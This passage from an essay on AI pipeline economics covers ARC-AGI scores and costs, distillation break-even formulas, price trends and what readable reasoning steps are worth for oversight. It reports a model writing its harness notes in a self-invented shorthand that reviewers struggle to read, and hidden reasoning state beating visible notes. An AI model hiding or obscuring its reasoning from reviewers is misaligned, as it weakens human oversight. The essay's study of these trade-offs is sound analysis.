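A pipeline's owner can also switch to the new model. Poetiq put GPT-5.2 into its loop in December 2025 and reported 75% on the public puzzles for less than $8 each. GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% on the semi-private puzzles for $1.90 each. Although the puzzle sets differ, these figures suggest that the loop added about 22 points at roughly four times the cost. Land's pipeline, which relied mostly on the same model, added 20 points at about 20 times the cost, or about 10 times if calculated from the cost of his public run.

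Both pipelines scored well above the models they were built from but below the next generation of models. Land expects a pipeline's advantage over its best component model to shrink as models improve. It must shrink on this test, because a model that scores 90% leaves a pipeline only 10 points to gain.

Later pipelines may have gained most of those points. IntuitionLabs reports 95.1% for a system by Imbue and 97.9% for one by Confluence Lab, but doesn't say which test set they used. The test set matters because developers can tune a system on the public puzzles, as Land did. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* warns that developers report their own scores on public sets, and that the foundation can't verify them.

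These comparisons don't measure distillation. Nothing in the published results indicates that OpenAI, Google or Anthropic trained the models that overtook these pipelines on Poetiq's or Land's outputs, and all three companies were improving their models in many other ways. The cost ratio of 16 between Poetiq and GPT-5.2 therefore reflects both the price of external reasoning and a generation of general progress. To separate the two effects, someone would have to train GPT-5.2 on the answers that Land's judges selected and test it on new puzzles.

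The puzzles also favour pipelines in a way that ordinary work may not, because a program can test a proposed rule on the example pairs and immediately reject it if it fails. The bakery has no examples of correctly chosen contracts to test against. An observer quoted by The Decoder objected that Poetiq's approach was specific to ARC-AGI and might not transfer to other tasks.

### Several attempts behind one name

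Some entries sold as single models may be pipelines that the provider runs internally. The clearest case is OpenAI's o3, which ARC Prize tested in December 2024 on ARC-AGI-1, the easier predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the entry used six samples per puzzle at one setting and 1,024 at the other. The six-sample version scored 75.7% on 100 puzzles and cost $26.80 per puzzle.

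Eleven months later, Gemini 3 Pro reached 75% for $0.49 per puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis*. That is 54 times cheaper than ARC Prize's original figure for o3, and about 400 times cheaper than the *Addendum*'s o3 figure of $200.

OpenAI now openly sells a pipeline as one product. The "ultra" setting of GPT-5.6 coordinates several agents working in parallel. GPT-5.2 Pro and Deep Think may also make several attempts internally. Their prices are consistent with this, since GPT-5.2 Pro cost eight times as much as GPT-5.2 and scored only 1.3 points higher. But longer reasoning or higher token prices could also explain the difference in cost.

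If GPT-5.2 Pro does work this way, Poetiq's ratio of 1.9 compares two pipelines, only one of which has visible steps. The ratio of 16 against ordinary GPT-5.2 is then a better guide to how much more several runs cost than one.

### Visible notes and hidden state in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's newest test, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that have no instructions, so the player has to work out the goal and rules by playing. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

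A game takes many model calls, so the harness has to carry information from one call to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two ways of doing this with the same model. In the Standard harness, the model writes notes that anyone can read and receives them again at the next call. In the Provider Adapter harness, OpenAI's software keeps the model's hidden reasoning between calls and compresses the conversation when it gets long. The table gives scores and costs for the whole semi-private test, with costs rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

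| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The hidden state gave better results for less money at every setting. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness.

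Because the scores are so far apart, the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses give a better estimate of the competitiveness penalty than the ratio of total costs. On those combinations, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, so the visible notes roughly doubled token use. ARC Prize also found that the adapter runs about 3.7 times faster by recorded time. The token estimate probably understates the penalty for the whole test, because it leaves out every game that Astra could solve only with the hidden state.

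This is the opposite of the earlier calculation for chains, where passing on a short note eventually became cheaper than keeping the whole history. That calculation assumed the note held everything the next step needed. Astra seems to have left useful work out of its notes and had to repeat it, since ARC Prize credits the adapter with letting the model reuse prior work. The same effect may explain why more reasoning made the test cheaper, since a model that works out a game sooner makes fewer calls.

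OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. It measured a rise in the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% when it kept the hidden reasoning and compressed long conversations. OpenAI and ARC Prize both changed the two features together, so neither test shows how much of the gain comes from hiding the reasoning. A harness could in principle keep a full, readable record and compress it openly.

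The notes in the Standard harness were also harder to read than a developer inspecting them would like. Astra wrote them in a shorthand it invented, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of moves. A person could decode this with effort, but it is much harder to read than the plain sentences the bakery's solvers use to explain a surcharge.

The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, has said that letting each provider choose its own settings creates "a potential parity issue". He considers this acceptable if the settings and the cost are clear. ARC Prize now publishes both results and uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies.

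Even the cheaper harness costs far more per game than a human tester. The semi-private set has 55 games, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, so Astra's best run cost about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 per game attempted and another $5 for each one completed.

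## When the cost of distillation is recovered

The competitiveness penalties so far compare running costs. A distilled model also has a fixed cost, because someone has to run the pipeline to collect records of its work (traces), train the model on them and test the result. The break-even volume is the number of queries after which the savings have repaid that cost:

*N* = *F* / (*P* − *D*)

where *F* is the fixed cost, *P* the cost of a query to the pipeline and *D* the cost of a query to the distilled model.

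Suppose a company collects 10,000 traces at $0.40 each and spends another $16,000 on training and testing, for a total of $20,000. If the distilled model answers each query for $0.03, the company saves $0.37 per query and recovers its money after about 54,000 queries.

The break-even volume depends on the difference between the two running costs and can't be calculated from their ratio alone. The bakery's pipeline costs only $0.022 more per question than its distilled model, so recovering the same $20,000 would take about 909,000 questions. One bakery will never ask that many, but a firm that compares contracts for thousands of bakeries might.

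### Fallbacks, errors and failed training

Some queries will be too hard for the distilled model. If a share *s* of them goes on to the pipeline after the distilled model has tried, and the distilled model makes *e* extra errors per query at a cost of *L* each, the saving per query falls to

(1 − *s*)*P* − *D* − *eL*

If the distilled model passes 15% of queries to the pipeline and there are no extra errors, the company saves $0.31 per query and breaks even after about 64,500 queries. The company also needs a way to recognise which queries to pass on. If the distilled model answers each query three times and passes it on whenever the answers differ, the saving falls to $0.25 per query and the break-even volume rises to 80,000.

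Errors can matter much more. Without a fallback, two extra errors per hundred queries at $5 each raise the break-even volume to 74,000. At $18.50 each, they cancel the whole saving, so the company never recovers its money. Where the distilled model is more accurate than its pipeline, as in some of Yu and colleagues' experiments, *e* is negative and break-even comes sooner.

Training can also fail. If each $16,000 attempt has an even chance of producing a usable model, the company should expect to pay for two attempts. Including the cost of the traces, the total is $36,000, which takes about 97,000 queries to recover.

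A distilled model has to reach these break-even volumes within its useful life. At 10,000 queries a month, the company in the basic example breaks even after five and a half months. If its task changes every three months and it has to distil again, each model handles only 30,000 queries and saves $11,100, which is $8,900 less than the cost of distillation. Reusing the test questions and training code might cut the cost of each later cycle to $8,000. Each later cycle would then make a profit of $3,100, and three of them would roughly recover the loss on the first.

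### What traces and training might really cost

Traces have a convenient property. Since each one costs as much as a pipeline query, *n* traces pay for themselves after

*n* × *P* / (*P* − *D*)

queries, whatever the level of prices. With the costs above, 10,000 traces take about 10,800 queries to repay. A company that already runs the pipeline for customers may have the traces in its logs, in which case they add almost nothing to the fixed cost.

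At open-model prices, even a large set of traces can be cheap. *AgentArk* collected debates on about 342,000 questions. If each debate used as many tokens as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's, the set would total 6.7 billion tokens. *Inference-Time Distillation* (Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lists prices for Llama 3.3 70B of $0.13 per million tokens read and $0.39 per million written, so the set would cost between $900 and $2,600. Debates among reasoning models are probably several times longer, but their cost would still be modest compared with a few months of an engineer's salary.

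Training can cost far more if the student needs extra general knowledge first. Capital One's 10-billion-weight student was trained on about 5 trillion tokens before it was trained on any of the pipeline's work. That takes 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, by the usual estimate of six per weight per token. Assuming chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, this extra training would cost about $420,000. At a saving of $0.37 per query, it would take 1.1 million queries to recover this expense alone. A bank could spread the expense over several products that use the same student.

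### Distillation through examples in the prompt

Sarukkai and colleagues did no training. They first ran an expensive teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a few hundred tasks and stored its plans, reasoning and actions. A cheaper student, GPT-4.1-mini, then did the remaining tasks. At every step, a search program found the stored moments most similar to the current one and added them to the student's prompt. The student then proposed an action three times. If the proposals agreed, the system carried out the action. Otherwise, it used the teacher for that step.

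The tests used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email and calendars.

| | ALFWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Stored teacher runs | 500 | 147 |
| Cost of those runs | $29.50 | $86.73 |
| Teacher, cost per task | $0.059 | $0.59 |
| Student with examples and fallback, cost per task | $0.024 | $0.17 |
| Steps sent to the teacher | 3.9% | 22% |
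| Success, student alone | 18% | 28% |
| Success, student with examples and fallback | 96% | 66% |
| Success, teacher | 89% | 83% |
| Break-even volume | 843 tasks | 207 tasks |

On ALFWorld the system costs 2.5 times less than the teacher and is more accurate. The higher accuracy comes from the examples, since the teacher reached 94% when given the same ones. The break-even volumes are tiny because they include only one fixed cost, the teacher's runs. They exclude staff time and the search over stored records, though the search should be cheap for a few hundred runs.

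The AppWorld break-even figure of 207 tasks does not account for the drop in success from 83% to 66%. The system saves $0.42 per task but fails on 17 more tasks in every 100, so the saving disappears if a failure costs more than about $2.50. Most of the drop comes from the hardest tasks, where the system succeeded 43% of the time and the teacher 71%. Sending all of the hardest tasks to the teacher raised overall success to 78% and cost 71% as much as using the teacher for every task. This approach recovers the cost of distillation after about 500 tasks, but a user has to know in advance which tasks are hard.

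The students' failures also show how such a system would work when the task changes. Sarukkai and colleagues examined 53 AppWorld tasks that the teacher solved but the student failed when it had examples and no fallback. A language model judge attributed 33 of these failures to missing examples. In one case, the student had to delete songs from a music queue, but none of its examples contained a deletion. A developer can fix such a gap by storing another teacher run, without retraining.

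The examples make prompts long. On ALFWorld the student read about 51,000 tokens per task and the teacher 16,000, so the student's total cost was only 2.5 times lower even though its price per input token was seven times lower. Sarukkai and colleagues didn't count prompt caching, which could lower the bill. Fine-tuning would make the examples unnecessary, and their fine-tuned student reached 94% on ALFWorld. If that student used as many tokens as the teacher, at the ordinary GPT-4.1-mini price, a task would cost about $0.008. If fine-tuning cost $1,000 more than the examples, it would then take about 60,000 tasks to recover the difference.

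On AppWorld, OpenAI's training service failed on the teacher's records, and a fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B solved none of the tasks even though its training had appeared to go normally. The team treats these failures as evidence that complex agents are hard to fine-tune, though a team with more time might have found the fault.

The teacher was a single agent, so the experiment doesn't measure what happens when examples replace a pipeline with several roles. But the student still works through a task in separate, readable steps, and a reviewer can see which examples it was given. This makes the method an attractive compromise for a developer who wants a lower bill and visible reasoning.

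### How fast prices are falling

All measurements show that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen over the past few years, but estimates of the rate vary widely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated a 13-fold fall per year in the cost of reaching a given level of performance with the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget.

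Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied archived token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. For models on the frontier of price and performance, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They say this is slower than earlier estimates from Epoch's researchers because newer models use more tokens per question, the data start later and so miss the first price cuts, and the fits include many more models. Individual rates varied widely around the average. On graduate science questions, the cost of the highest scores fell about 31-fold a year, while the cost of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. For software repair, the data are too sparse to rule out no fall at all.

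*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found a much slower fall in price. It estimated each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, then calculated how the price per token at a given capability changed across all the models on sale. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), or 1.7-fold. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when cheap new models joined the index, and the price did not fall between January and July 2026.

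The results differ partly because Zhu averages over the whole market, while the other researchers track the cheapest way to reach a fixed level of capability. This doesn't fully explain the difference, since prices for even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell only 37% to 57% a year. The period probably matters too, because Gundlach and colleagues' data include most of 2024 and stop before the months of 2026 when prices were flat.

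For a pipeline, the price of a completed task matters more than the price of a token. Zhu could not establish that the price per task had risen or fallen, and withdrew a result about it from the paper's first version. The only token counts available dated from the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. The data also cover just 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch's 13-fold figure, too few to test it. Gundlach and colleagues used token counts for each benchmark run, so their evidence on the price per task is better, at least for exam-style questions.

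### What falling prices do to the break-even volume

If tokens become ten times cheaper for both designs, the pipeline in the example costs $0.04 per query and the distilled model $0.003. The ratio is still 13.3, but the saving per query falls from $0.37 to $0.037. The traces also become ten times cheaper, but if training and testing still cost $16,000, the break-even volume rises from 54,000 to about 443,000 queries. It would stay at 54,000 only if the whole fixed cost also fell tenfold, and the salaries of the people who run the tests are unlikely to fall that much.

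An existing distilled model may not get cheaper as prices fall. Most of the decline that Zhu measured came from new models, while the prices of existing ones dropped only 7% a year. The pipeline's owner can switch each call to a new, cheaper model, but the distilled model's owner has to distil again to benefit. If the distilled model stays at $0.03 while the pipeline keeps getting cheaper at equal quality, the saving will eventually disappear.

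The table applies four yearly rates of price decline to the example. The lowest is Zhu's, the middle two are the ends of Gundlach and colleagues' range, and the highest is Epoch's. The second column assumes that both designs get cheaper and that training and testing still cost $16,000. The last two columns assume that only the pipeline gets cheaper.

| Yearly fall in price | Break-even for a model made a year later | Time until the pipeline costs $0.03 | Queries a year needed to recover $20,000 by then |
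|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 83,000 | 5.1 years | 35,000 |
| 5 times | 227,000 | 1.6 years | 110,000 |
| 10 times | 443,000 | 1.1 years | 158,000 |
| 13 times | 573,000 | 1.0 years | 176,000 |

Any steady volume would eventually recover the $20,000 if prices stayed constant, but falling prices set a minimum volume. A company with 100,000 queries a year would recover its money if prices fell at the slowest of these rates, but not at the other three. It might do better to wait for a cheaper model than to train one. In an extreme case, new general models overtook the pipelines on the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard within days.

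Users who always want the best available answers have instead faced rising costs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the top-scoring model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the newest models are larger or reason for longer. If both designs in the example became three times as expensive, the break-even volume would fall to about 25,000 queries, even though the traces would also cost more. But the distilled model would have to match the best available models, which change every few months, so it might be replaced before it answered that many queries.

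### Why high volume favours distillation

At ten million queries a year, the example pipeline costs $4 million to run and the distilled model costs $300,000. A competitor that had distilled its pipeline could charge $0.05 per query and recover the $20,000 it spent on distillation after a million queries. If the task is stable and the answers are equally good, a company still running the full pipeline couldn't compete on price, because it would lose $0.35 per query by matching that charge.

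The same logic applies to general-purpose models. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, approximates the compute an AI system uses over its lifetime as

*ND* + *C* + *dNI*

Here *N* is the number of weights, *D* the number of training tokens, *C* the compute for later stages of training, *d* the number of answers the system gives and *I* the number of tokens per answer. (*N* and *D* have different meanings in the break-even formula.) With a trillion weights, ten trillion training tokens and a thousand tokens per answer, the total compute used for answering exceeds that of the first stage of training after ten billion answers. If a pipeline needs ten times as many tokens per answer, this happens after one billion answers.

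Ord writes that running leading commercial systems apparently already takes more compute than training them. Their developers therefore have a strong reason to move reasoning into training, where they pay for it once. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, makes a similar point: a developer can spread training compute over all later use, but can raise inference compute only so far before the system is too expensive to be useful.

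Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, argues that harder tasks often need more steps, and that more reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more of those steps into each pass through the network. This agrees with the theory of sequential work described earlier. On such tasks the distilled model also has to write long outputs, which raises *D* and reduces the saving.

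### Tasks on which pipelines can survive

Low volume is the simplest reason to keep a pipeline instead of distilling it. A company that asks the example pipeline 500 questions a year pays $200 a year and would need 108 years to recover the cost of distillation. Frequent changes to the task also delay recovery, because it starts over with each new version.

It is less clear that a task's high value protects a pipeline from being replaced by a distilled model. In a separate post, Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% reliability horizon, the length at which they succeed half the time, for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. Work that a person would do for $1,000 would then cost $30 with a single model. A pipeline that costs 5.4 times as much, as in the bakery example, would cost $162. A buyer could easily afford that, since it is still far less than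 the cost of a person.

But distilling the pipeline would save $132 per task. If training required 1,000 traces at $162 each, plus $16,000 for training and testing, the savings would cover the cost after about 1,350 tasks. Keeping the pipeline for expensive work therefore makes sense only if there are too few similar tasks to train on, or if mistakes are costly enough to outweigh the savings. For example, the pipeline would be worth the extra $132 if it lowered the chance of a $10,000 mistake by 1.4 percentage points. That improvement seems quite plausible with models that fail half the time.

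A developer may also lack permission to distil. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms have barred customers from using outputs to develop competing models. Such a clause may or may not cover a narrow in-house tool, depending on its wording. A developer can avoid the question by building the pipeline from open models whose licences allow distillation. Using outputs as examples in a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so a ban on training might not cover it, but a broader clause could. These terms can stop a customer from distilling a pipeline built on the provider's model, but they don't stop the provider from training its next model to do the same work.

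### A new pipeline on top of each distilled model

A distilled model can become the component of a better pipeline, so distillation doesn't have to end the use of pipelines. Ord discusses repeating this process, as in iterated amplification. The economics then depend mainly on how much the external procedure still adds after many rounds.

After 40 days of training, the network in the Go program AlphaGo Zero could no longer learn anything useful from its own search. According to Forethought, the network alone then had an Elo rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional player, while the network with search had 5,185. By the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Distillation had made the network very strong, but the best play still required search, with thousands of network calls per move.

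Go has exact rules and a definite winner, so a gap this large may not appear in language tasks. Ord also warns that repeated distillation of language models might stall early, need ever larger models or take years of engineering. But if repeated distillation works, each round would give developers a cheap model for most queries and a pipeline built around it for the hardest ones. The cheaper model would also lower the pipeline's cost.

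Another consequence, according to Ord, could be less transparency. If a developer runs the expensive reasoning only inside its own training programme, outsiders may not know how capable its best systems have become. Customers and regulators would also not see the readable steps that the reasoning produces.

### What inspectable steps would have to be worth

Keeping the example pipeline in service instead of its distilled model costs an extra $0.37 per query, and someone has to consider the visible steps worth that price. If the steps let a reviewer catch one additional $100 mistake in every 250 queries, they are worth $0.40 per query before counting the reviewer's time. But a minute of that time costs $0.50 at $30 an hour, more than the whole pipeline query. Where a person reads every step, labour is therefore the larger expense, and distillation would save less than half of the total. Where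 nobody reads the steps, the company pays the extra $0.37 for an option to review them that it never uses.

Few people have said explicitly how much extra cost they would accept for the sake of oversight. The clearest statements come from the exchange described earlier, in which Christiano rejected a tenfold slowdown and Yudkowsky thought a twentyfold one was perhaps tolerable. The example's penalty of 13.3 lies between the two. Both men were discussing competition between whole AI projects, so their figures apply only loosely to the price of a query, and neither figure is a company's commitment to pay.

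A developer can also get some oversight for much less than the full penalty. If the distilled model answers every query and the pipeline repeats a random 10% of them, the average cost per query is $0.07, a little over twice that of the distilled model alone, and the break-even volume rises only to about 61,000 queries. Comparing the answers would show how often the two disagree and on what kinds of question, but not how the distilled model reached its answers, since only the pipeline produces readable steps.
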